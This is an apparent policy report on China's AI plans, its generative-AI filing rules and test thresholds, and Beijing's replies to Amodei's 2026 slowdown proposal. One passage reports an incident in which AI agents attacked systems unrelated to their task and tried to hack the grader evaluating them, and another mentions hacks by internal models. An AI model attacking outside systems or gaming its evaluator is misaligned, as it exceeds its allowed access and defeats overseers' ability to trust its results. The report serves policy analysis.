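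DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* presents specialists' differing interpretations of the same page-and-a-half report. Helen Toner of CSET noted that the report did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even language models, and that the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an older kind of machine-learning researcher who worked on computer vision. But she acknowledged that the leadership might simply not want outsiders to see it discussing the newer issues. The independent researcher Kristy Loke thought that China believed it could win its competition with the United States through adoption. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote, "For Xi and the Politburo, game on for AI supremacy," and pointed to Xi's demand for independent chips and software.

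Loke and Triolo both go beyond the report, which does not name the United States. Triolo relies mostly on timing. American chip controls were tightening, and Chinese leaders increasingly worried that Washington wanted AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Loke relies on a 2020 slogan of Xi's about science serving the economy. Her reading fits what the government did next rather better.

### Seventy per cent of what?

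Four months later, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or the AI Plus opinions, backed the preference for applications with numerical targets. The opinions cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and China should be a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

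The council did not say what the 70 per cent would be a share of, so the target does not necessarily mean that 70 per cent of Chinese companies, or of the economy, will be using AI. Its examples of smart devices include connected cars, phones, computers, robots, household appliances and wearables, so ordinary sales of new phones might bring the country much closer to the target without changing how factories work. A strict official could instead count only businesses that use agents in their daily operations. Until someone publishes a definition, officials could easily report that the target had been met, and others would have difficulty checking.

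Lower levels of government are nevertheless adopting the targets. In July 2026 the Chongqing Municipal People's Government adopted the figure of more than 90 per cent by 2030 in its own five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026). It also set a target of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the "intelligent economy". That is a quarter of the 2017 plan's national target for the core AI industry in the same year, so either the old target has become too modest or Chongqing is counting generously. The ministries also set a numerical target for manufacturing in their plan, which in CSET's translation calls for selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

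The AI Plus opinions don't mention AGI, superintelligence or a contest with other countries. The Jamestown Foundation reads AI Plus and related documents as a commitment to AGI, but it must be relying on something other than the wording of the opinions. The State Council did promise to support new model designs, more efficient training, AI chips and very large computing clusters, but it listed these later in the document, under basic support for the six fields.

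China could still meet these targets if training paused, though some uses the council wants, such as agents doing dangerous jobs, may need better models. No deadline in the opinions depends on how strong the best Chinese model is or how it compares with an American one.

### Half a sentence on general AI

In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* puts the number at 30, so the total evidently depends on what one counts, but the increase is large either way.

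The headline targets are a better guide to priorities. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated into English by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, sets targets for 20 indicators. None of them measures AI, so no official would miss a headline target just because Chinese models were behind American ones. The closest indicators are core digital industries' share of GDP, which should rise from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent, and spending on research and development, which should grow by more than 7 per cent a year. The planners labelled both "anticipatory" and reserved "binding" for indicators such as years of schooling, grain production capacity and clean air.

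*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* explains the order of the two chapters most concerned with developing and using AI. The first is about building the foundations, meaning chips, computing power, data and algorithms, and the second is about using AI to raise productivity across the economy. The previous plan had treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research. The new plan promises only feasibility studies for very large computing clusters. It also promises cheaper computing for small and medium-sized companies, as one would expect from a government that wants many users.

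After a list that includes AI agents and robots, the chapter on foundations says China will explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, though it can also mean AI that is merely general-purpose. EUCLERA's translation says China is "actively exploring" these paths, but the Chinese sentence, as quoted in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively".

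According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the term "general AI" had not appeared in a major national policy document since the Politburo briefly mentioned it in 2023. The article considers its return notable but the wording deliberately cautious, since "exploring" commits nobody to a date or a method. The writer Johanna Costigan similarly told DigiChina that the premier's annual work report, from the same month, left the term out. She took this to mean that Beijing considers general AI worth researching over several years but not urgent enough for a one-year programme. She also thought that the Chinese term stressed how many uses a system has, while American definitions stress its likeness to human intelligence.

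*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argues that planners who gave less than half a sentence in 140 pages to the most important invention in history probably did not understand it. That is possible, but they may also have understood the idea and doubted it, or believed it and chosen not to say so. The phrase is too short to show which. A second reference is easy to miss. In a box on brain science, between new treatments for brain diseases and a section on cancer drugs, the planners promise to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". This does little to settle the question either.

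Before March 2026, China's main AI plans did not address AGI. AGI is now among the subjects that the state wants researchers to explore, but the AI chapters still do not mention superintelligence or give any ministry the job of reaching AGI first.

Readers disagree about how competitive the plan is. Chorzempa found it strikingly similar to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, because both present AI as crucial to strategic competition and call for accelerating its development and spread. He quoted the Chinese plan's military metaphors and its aim of winning the initiative in "fierce international competition". Caixin called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

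The disagreement shrinks when the strong language is matched to the technologies it covers. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) says China has pledged "extraordinary measures" to become a leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields. In EUCLERA's translation, the passage on such measures lists integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI appears in the next section, with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. There, the planners ask for faster breakthroughs in theory and technology but not for unconventional measures.

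The emergency is about chips and other things that foreigners can refuse to sell. This helps explain why Beijing would care more about the chip controls in Amodei's plan than about extra time at the frontier, which the Five-Year Plan sets no deadline for reaching.

### Plans for other countries

China also has plans for how the rest of the world should develop AI. In the 2017 plan, the government called for new international AI organisations and joint standards. It has since proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, an action plan for building other countries' AI capacity in 2024, and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026, *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*). In the Five-Year Plan, it promised to promote the creation of a World AI Cooperation Organisation, as well as an international centre for applying AI and a platform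 for cooperation among the countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

Whenever the domestic plans discuss foreign countries, they repeat the principle that every country is entitled to develop AI. In the AI Plus opinions, the State Council described AI as "an international public good", called for an open system based on equal rights, and said China would help poorer countries take part on fair terms. It also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The Five-Year Plan repeats the language of equal rights and adds support for the AI capacity of the Global South (roughly, the developing countries).

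This principle lets Beijing object to American chip controls on behalf of other countries as well as itself. It would also make some mutual slowdowns awkward. If China and the United States agreed to stop at the present frontier and kept everyone else below it, China would be denying other countries the right it has spent years defending. A limit on only the most powerful models would fit the principle better, because a government that wants AI for clinics and farms can use much weaker ones. Beijing could even present such a limit as giving poorer countries time to catch up.

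Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk think Beijing is seeking commercial and political advantage. A country that sets the standards for a technology can build them around what its own companies already do. They argue that if Chinese rules spread, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell their models abroad, while American companies will face higher costs and political dilemmas, since Chinese AI rules also protect the Party from unwelcome speech. They accept that Chinese diplomacy may so far have been more performance than substance, but think it still earns goodwill in developing countries. They advise Washington to take part in these forums rather than treat them as a threat to American sovereignty.

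American experience with mobile networks makes their concern reasonable. R. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official, recalled in the Brookings podcast how officials despaired at depending on 5G equipment made in other countries. He blamed standards, manufacturing and too little investment at the right time. He regards cheap Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, as the same strategy again.

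But a government can want commercial advantage and also mean what it says about helping poor countries. Loke thought Xi's remarks of April 2025 showed a growing commitment to helping them, and Toner expected the theme to continue because the United States was withdrawing from international leadership. Wong and Fedasiuk's argument requires only that the countries that accept China's offers become customers, which could happen even if the offers are sincere.

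### The case that China is running a different race

Matt Sheehan and the technology analyst Selina Xu have probably made the fullest case that the United States and China are not competing for the same thing. They made it in 2025 on a podcast of the Center for Humane Technology, an American organisation that campaigns on the harms of technology. In Sheehan's account, the founders of the leading American laboratories believed from the start that AGI would come and quickly turn into superintelligence, while Chinese officials ask how AI can upgrade the economy, give the Party greater control, and help the country escape the middle-income trap, in which growth stalls before a country becomes rich.

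Sheehan's best evidence is that the government tells its officials that if they subsidise an AI company, they should choose an application that suits their area. Nobody is telling them to give the country's computing power to DeepSeek, although its founder believes in AGI. American export controls have left China short of advanced chips, and a laboratory cannot train models on chips that are running a hospital's AI system. A government secretly trying to build superintelligence quickly would be unlikely to ask every province to use its chips for something else.

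Kyle Chan of Brookings says Beijing treated computers and the internet in much the same way, as technologies that were important in themselves but became far more powerful once they had spread through society. Edelman agreed that Chinese policy was about using AI in factories while American laboratories chased benchmarks, but he also thought the idea of a race was "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States. A government can take a race seriously and still think the country that uses AI most will win.

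The chip shortage supports Sheehan's argument, but it could also explain the plans differently. Beijing may favour applications because it believes in them or because it lacks the chips to compete at the frontier, and the documents would look much the same in either case.

How much Beijing would gain from a slowdown depends on why it emphasizes applications. If it believes in them, a year in which American models stopped improving would help it only a little. If it is making the best of a chip shortage, the same year would give Chinese companies the time they need to build chips and catch up. What Beijing does as chips become more plentiful could show which explanation is right. It would spread the new chips widely if it believes in applications, but start to concentrate them if it had been waiting for the chance. The promised feasibility studies for very large clusters are consistent with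 either explanation.

An American slowdown would help China gain ground in making AI models, but it could hurt China in getting people to use them, which its plans stress most. If the AI Futures Project's strictest proposal confined American companies to serving customers, those companies would have good reason to cut prices and look for buyers in the countries where Chinese models now sell because they are cheap.

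### What plans leave out

Published plans are good evidence of what officials will try to deliver, but not always of what the leadership will get. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that local governments had raced to build data centres to meet their targets, often without asking whether the local grid could power them or anyone wanted to use them. In response, the Five-Year Plan gives the central government more say over where data centres are built. Schaefer also links the plan's efforts to pool computing power across the country to the American controls, which mean China has to get more work out of the chips it already has. As with the data centres, provinces may report that they have met the 90 per cent target while the gains in productivity fail to appear.

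Published plans are much weaker evidence about secret programmes. Sheehan told the Center for Humane Technology that he could not rule out a bunker in western China where the state was slowly collecting chips for an enormous data centre. Xu thought that smuggling enough chips would be impossible to hide from intelligence agencies or from Nvidia, the American company that makes them. Tristan Harris, who hosted the discussion, mentioned that the authorities had begun tracking the passports of DeepSeek's employees. This could mean that the authorities regarded them rather like nuclear scientists, or equally that they wanted to avoid losing valuable staff to foreign companies.

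China has made some of its plans for military AI public. According to Janes, a defence intelligence company, the Five-Year Plan prioritises the armed forces' move towards "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI and more unmanned and autonomous systems. The plan is only an outline, so it does not specify how much of the best hardware the forces will get.

Plans also don't show how the government would respond to surprises. The 2021 plan mentioned AI six times, but within two years ChatGPT had made it one of the leadership's main concerns. Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told DigiChina that the country had added about 950 gigawatts of solar power in five years, far more than the same plan had set out, and that it usually exceeds its clean energy targets. China might therefore do more on general AI by 2030 than the cautious phrase about it suggests.

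China's legislature adopted the newest plan shortly before Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could exploit previously unknown software flaws on an unprecedented scale, so the planners in Beijing could not take this into account. Wong and Fedasiuk thought the announcement might be changing even Washington's preference for light regulation.

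## How China regulates generative models

A regulator sometimes has to choose between faster AI development and tighter control, even though a plan can promise both. The binding rules that the CAC has issued for AI services since 2022 show what Beijing has chosen so far. They also help test Alvin Graylin's claims that China regulates AI more heavily than the United States and that this has hardly slowed Chinese companies.

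### From news feeds to chatbots

The CAC's rules for chatbots grew out of its rules for older products. In March 2022 it began to regulate recommendation algorithms, the software that determines which posts, videos or goods a person sees first. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) lists the main duties. Companies must let people turn personalised recommendations off, offer a restricted mode for children, and not use people's shopping habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its owner must also assess its security and file the algorithm with the regulator. This phrase covers roughly any service through which people might spread opinions or organise, and the CAC used it for websites before it turned to AI.

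China's rules on "deep synthesis" took effect in January 2023. The legal term covers text, voices, music, images and virtual people made by AI. Both the companies that supply the technology and those that run the service must file under these rules. They must also verify their users' identities, keep records, and label synthetic material that people could mistake for real (Carr 2026, *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*).

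Those rules took effect about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They already applied to AI-generated text, but within months the CAC proposed separate rules for generative AI. The final version, the Interim Measures, came into force on 15 August 2023. Despite the name, they are still China's main binding rules for chatbots.

### What the CAC gave up in 2023

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng compare the draft with the final text clause by clause. They think several changes came from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes linked to MIIT. The table uses DigiChina's English translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), and AGORA's English translation of the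 final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that no one offers to the public | Apparently covered | Exempt |
| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Companies must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that it is accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve it |
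| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, correct the model and report it, with no deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Only services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' real identities | Required | Not mentioned |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Suspension or termination, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension |
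| Political content | Must reflect the "Socialist Core Values" | Must uphold them, and must not harm the nation's image |

The CAC dropped the draft's accuracy rule, which would have made every chatbot illegal because a language model generates likely sentences and cannot guarantee that they are true. It also dropped a ban on output that "may upset economic order or social order", which could have covered almost anything, but kept the specific bans on subversion, separatism and other political offences.

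Some of the concessions are smaller than they look. The biggest fine in the draft was about $14,000, and companies that break the Interim Measures can still face penalties under other laws. The deep-synthesis rules already require companies to verify users' identities. The final text is tougher in one respect. Sun and Zeng read the draft as requiring companies only to describe their training data and algorithms, but inspectors can now demand the data itself and technical help.

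The provision most relevant to a slowdown is the exemption for companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. It appears in the final Interim Measures, which seven agencies signed. In DigiChina's translation, the draft applied to "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as to public services. The original Chinese can also mean research, development and use for the purpose of serving the public. On that reading, the CAC never intended to regulate research that wasn't meant to serve the public, and the final text only made this clear.

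Six of those agencies, including the growth-minded NDRC and MIIT, had not signed the draft. The final text promises "equal emphasis on development and security" and "tolerant and cautious" supervision, and adds articles encouraging new algorithms, chips and shared computing resources.

In 2023 Beijing gave way on the demands that would have stopped companies from building chatbots, but kept almost all of those that prevent chatbots from criticising the Party. This was a fairly easy compromise, because a company can usually train a model to avoid politics without making it much worse at mathematics or programming. The episode is weaker evidence of what Beijing would do if it could keep control of AI only by developing it more slowly.

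### Taking a chatbot through filing

A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot running on another company's approved model can register it with the local cyberspace office, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). If the company has trained its own model, it must go through a longer national procedure called filing (*bei'an*).

A company begins by assessing itself under a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET translated the standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). It replaced a technical document from February 2024, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Some of the large companies that are assessed under the 2025 standard helped to draft it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud business.

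Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of the socialist core values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation. The other two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. None of the 31 covers helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computers or escaping human control.

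The start-up first checks its training data. It samples each source, such as a website or a public dataset, before collecting from it, and must exclude the whole source if more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collecting, then filters everything that remains. It needs consent to use personal information and must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with Chinese data, though no one defines the proportion.

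Next the provider tests the model. It needs at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out unacceptable answers, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should answer. The provider must update all of these questions at least once a month, and a separate list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords every week.

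| Check | Required result, 2024 and 2025 | Place in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Bad material in one data source | At most 5% | Main text |
| Acceptable items among at least 4,000 checked by hand | At least 96% | Reference appendix |
| Acceptable items when software checks at least 10% of the data | At least 98% | Reference appendix |
| Acceptable answers to at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% | Main text |
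| Refusals among at least 300 questions the model should refuse | At least 95% | Reference appendix |
| Refusals among at least 300 questions it should answer | At most 5% | Reference appendix |

A model can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. It must also refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and no more than 15 of the 300 it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the start-up cannot pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

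The 90 per cent rule applies to the model's output before any filtering, so the start-up has to train the model to comply and can't rely on a filter alone. This makes the rule one of the few parts of Chinese regulation that affect how models are trained.

Under the 2024 document, the start-up could assess itself or hire an outside assessor. Its report had to give a result for each requirement and be signed by the company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person responsible for checking legality. A company that failed some requirements could still write a report, explaining the failures and how it planned to fix them.

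The start-up then applies through its local cyberspace office, and the national CAC completes the filing. The start-up also files its algorithm under the 2022 rules. In practice, a company needs the regulator's approval, even though the word "filing" suggests that it only has to inform the regulator. Samm Sacks (2026), a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, writes in the *Financial Times* that regulators review a service before its launch, mainly to check whether the model complies with censorship rules.

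After the launch, the start-up must display the model's name and filing number, handle complaints, report illegal content and employ people to monitor the output. It must assess the model again after every important update. Inspectors can ask how it trained the model, and regulators can suspend the service if violations are serious or the start-up refuses to correct them. The law firm Merits & Tree notes in its July 2026 *人工智能月刊* that the first stage of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That is several times the number of approved services and apps, so many developers seem to have been operating outside the system.

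By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 apps and functions that use filed models. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. The CAC completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Foreign companies also file. Yicai (第一财经), a business news outlet, reported in November 2026 that Apple had extended the filing for its AI service from phones to tablets and laptops.

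These figures show that the CAC has not stopped the flow of new products. But they include only successes, so they do not show how many companies failed, gave up or waited for months.

It is also uncertain how strictly officials apply the standard. The "T" in GB/T marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, although its drafters wrote it to support filing. The 2024 document had most of its test figures in the main text, and the 2025 standard moves several of them to an appendix "for reference". CSET's editors doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

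### Labels, companions and agents

Since September 2025, binding rules have required companies to label AI-generated content with a mark that people can see or hear and with hidden data in the file that identifies its source. Platforms must check for the hidden data and warn users when they suspect that a post is synthetic. Merits & Tree's February 2026 issue reports a crackdown on false information spread without AI labels. The rules add work for companies and make deception harder, but they do not limit how capable a model can be.

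The legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026. In a new article, it promised to support AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and to improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and supervision, but it gave developers no specific duties. It also raised the law's maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan. Because the Interim Measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties, companies now risk far larger fines than those the CAC proposed and then abandoned in 2023.

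The binding rules on human-like companions took effect in July 2026. The draft, as quoted in the legal guide Chambers, covered AI that imitates human personality, thinking and ways of communicating to interact with people emotionally. Sacks visited China that summer and found many technology companies worried about complying with the new rules, which deal with chatbots whose users might harm themselves. Some companies removed their AI agents from app stores rather than risk a violation. Only one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October was a human-like companion.

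That is better evidence of a chilling effect than any recorded for ordinary chatbots. But it concerns one kind of product, and a company that withdraws a virtual girlfriend can keep training the model behind it.

The main new text on AI agents is a set of opinions that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued in May 2026. Such opinions guide officials and set no penalties of their own for companies. An agent that the public can use to generate text or images must still comply with the Interim Measures. China has no binding rule that limits how long an agent may work without human approval, or what it may do inside the company that built it.

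### The AI law that keeps not arriving

China has been promising a general AI law since 2023. The State Council intended to send a draft to the legislature in 2024, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), but the government has never published it. Scholars published a separate draft that would require licences for AI activities on a "negative list" and simple registration for everything else. Such a law could control dangerous capabilities if officials put them on the list, but the scholars proposed the two tiers partly to spare companies excessive paperwork.

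The State Council left the draft AI law out of its 2025 legislative plan, according to an article by the law professor Zhang Linghan quoted in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. By March 2026 the legislature's chairman, Zhao Leji, was promising only to step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026).

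Officials then sounded more urgent. According to the National Law Review, the State Council said in May 2026 that it would accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for AI's healthy development. On the same day, Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) listed bills on subjects such as teachers, childcare and state-owned assets. The NDRC promised in July to speed up the AI law, but Xinhua's account of the legislature's August session lists no AI bill.

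The delay could mean that ministries disagree, that officials want to see how the technology develops, or that they are afraid of burdening an industry they are trying to promote. At the July briefing, the technology news site IT Home reported, the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He also boasted that DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had released models with around a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and that people had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times. He would probably not have boasted about this if he wanted smaller or slower models.

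### Do the rules slow laboratories?

To see where the rules could slow a laboratory, it helps to follow a model from its first experiments to its release.

The generative AI rules barely apply to researchers while they are experimenting. They need no permission to hire staff, rent chips or begin training, however large the model. Under the exemption for internal use, a Chinese company could build the most capable model in the world, keep it private and use it to speed up its own research without filing it. Sun and Zeng mention an expert opinion on the CAC's own WeChat account that supports exempting internal use and even the supply of generative AI between companies. They add that the older recommendation and deep-synthesis rules have no such exemption, so a product that only businesses use may still be subject to them.

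A company that plans to release a model has to consider the data rules before training, because it cannot easily remove a bad source months later. If 6 per cent of a foreign news site is unacceptable, the company cannot use the other 94 per cent either. Discarding useful data could weaken a model, and employing people to check data costs money. But the rules probably slow the best laboratories only slightly, because the same checks would remove spam and other unwanted text. The rules would hurt more if much of the world's best scientific writing failed the checks, which seems unlikely.

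The clearest delay comes at release. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, more than five months later and after the Interim Measures took effect. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had completed their filings by 4 September. Baidu could still improve the model while it waited, but such a delay can slow research indirectly, because a laboratory earns less and learns less from its users.

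Companies also face uncertainty about future regulation. A contributor to DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan argued that the state usually puts off sweeping intervention until a problem is visible, systematic and politically important. The state treated internet companies permissively in their early years and has done the same with generative AI. But it can then change course abruptly and frighten investors, as it did in its crackdown on technology companies. Sacks likewise finds that Chinese rules often follow incidents at home, such as protests by taxi drivers in Wuhan after Baidu introduced driverless taxis there.

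So Graylin is probably right that regulation hasn't slowed Chinese laboratories much, although the industry might have grown faster without it. The evidence is more useful for ruling out a large effect than for measuring a small one. The chip shortage also makes any effect hard to isolate, since a laboratory short of computing power would progress more slowly under any rules.

None of the binding rules on generative AI limits how capable a model may become. They set no ceiling on computing power and do not require a company to stop training if its model learns to hack or to deceive people. The 2024 filing document came closest, telling companies to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as malware and biological weapons. But it set no test or pass rate for these dangers, and the main text of the 2025 standard omits the passage. Chinese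 officials now address such dangers mostly in the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework.

### Stricter about what?

Carr thinks the American debate has a "China-shaped hole" in it. In her view, Amodei's plan treats China as the difficult country that joins last, although China already has many of the measures he proposes, including safety assessments, technical standards and government oversight. She accepts that the Chinese system differs from having independent evaluators inside AI companies, but says it performs some of the same functions.

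Under both the Chinese rules and Amodei's plan, a company cannot decide entirely for itself when its product is ready for the public. But the evaluators in Amodei's plan would look for dangerous abilities, while the Chinese standard lets a company write its own test questions, most of which deal with politics, discrimination and other people's rights. A model could therefore pass every Chinese test and still be very good at breaking into computers.

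The hacks by internal models that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 illustrate this difference. If a Chinese company had built such a model and used it only internally, the Interim Measures would not have required the company to file it beforehand. Hacking is a crime in China, so the authorities could have acted afterwards. To prevent such an accident, a rule would have to apply before public release, which is when the Chinese procedure begins.

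Beijing also appears to regulate for reasons other than protecting itself. Sacks agrees that censorship is central to the system, but she argues that Chinese officials care about other things too. Her examples are the companion rules and a September 2026 decision by China's highest court that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable when those systems injure people or damage their property. Academics with ties to the government want to go further and make AI companies prove that they were not responsible. Such liability could give companies a reason to be careful about dangerous abilities, which the filing procedure ignores.

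China regulates AI more strictly than America in some areas and less strictly in others. China requires a government review before a chatbot reaches the public, which America generally does not. But Chinese companies have to do much more to stop their models from insulting revolutionary martyrs than to show that the models cannot help with cyberattacks. Some American states have gone further than Beijing on the dangers of the most capable models. California passed a law in 2025 that makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and Illinois adopted an AI safety law in July 2026.

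The filing system is more useful as a way to carry out an agreed slowdown than as evidence of what Beijing wants. The CAC already knows who offers generative AI to the public, can ask how they trained it, and can suspend a service. Officials could probably add tests for hacking or weapons knowledge to the existing procedure by revising the standard, without waiting for an AI law. This could delay the release of dangerous models. To slow their development, Beijing would also have to end or narrow the 2023 exemption.

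## How Beijing has answered American calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for an American slowdown, which gave Chinese officials, newspapers and advisers a specific proposal to respond to. Their replies are the most direct evidence of what Beijing thinks of the idea, because it did not write its plans or its chatbot rules with an American slowdown in mind. The replies are hard to interpret, partly because few of the people who replied speak for the government, and partly because Amodei also asked for tighter limits on China in the same essay.

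### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The other was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

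Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and would report incidents, much as some regulators place supervisors inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may progress unchecked. They would need government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify it. Amodei did not insist on this order. He thought that even an extra year or two spent making models safe could greatly reduce the risk.

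Anthropic promised to take the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did, and Amodei asked governments to make the other companies follow. But that step only lets outsiders watch a company, without requiring it to train its models more slowly.

But in the part of the essay about China, Amodei wanted both the chip controls and a crackdown by Washington on distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as believing that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. According to Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), he also said that democratic countries should slow down only as far as they could without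 losing that lead.

These two requests depend on each other. If chip controls widened the American lead, American companies could slow down and still stay ahead. From Beijing's point of view, however, China would be held back so that American companies could slow down.

### The government's reply

The highest-ranking person known to have responded to the essay is Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, who answered a question about it at a regular press briefing on 14 September. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "bears on the well-being of all humanity" and that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive development". He said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest.

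In Xinhua's account, Guo did not mention the United States, Anthropic, chips or the American lead, and he took no position on how fast anyone should develop AI. "Fear-mongering" could refer to warnings that AI will escape human control or to warnings about China. "Confrontation" and "vicious competition" describe the chip controls better than the slowdown, since companies that agree to slow down are competing less.

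Journalists filled in what Guo had left out in different ways. Xinhua reported that he had spoken after laboratory chiefs called for slower development, but did not mention the chip controls. The Associated Press article *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) presented his answer as a response to the proposed limits on China. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that Beijing had dismissed calls for a slowdown, even as its minister of state security was warning about the risks of AI.

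The *Global Times* published two interpretations of Guo's words. Chen applied them to Amodei's remarks about staying ahead of China, while two days later Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, called them a response to the "slow down" narrative. In December, Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, wrote that the ministry had dismissed the proposals as fear-mongering meant to preserve American supremacy. Guo may well think so, but Xinhua's report does not include that accusation.

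Guo also had good reason to be vague. Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump ten days later and was expected to discuss AI governance with him. A spokesman would not have wanted to commit Xi to an answer beforehand.

The commerce ministry's position is less clear. Stan presented its remark about American "technological hegemony" as a response to the essay, and found it odd that the ministry had treated an executive's blog post as White House policy. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), which summarises the *Global Times* coverage, more plausibly describes the ministry as rejecting American accusations that Chinese companies had distilled American models on an industrial scale. If so, the remark may not concern the slowdown, and Guo's answer would be the government's only known response to the essay.

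According to Stan's headline, Beijing also called Amodei's plan a "Cold War script". The phrase appears in neither Xinhua's report of Guo's answer nor the commerce ministry remark that Stan quotes. It may come from a separate *Global Times* commentary that circulated on WeChat, in which case it would not be a government statement.

### The arguments in the *Global Times*

The *Global Times* ran at least four reports on the subject between 14 and 18 September. Unlike Guo, the academics and analysts it quoted gave reasons.

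Ma Jihua, a telecoms industry analyst, told Qi that American officials refused to slow down, and American technology companies talked about slowing down, for the same reason: to keep their lead over China. He argued that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no company would really slow down, saying, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

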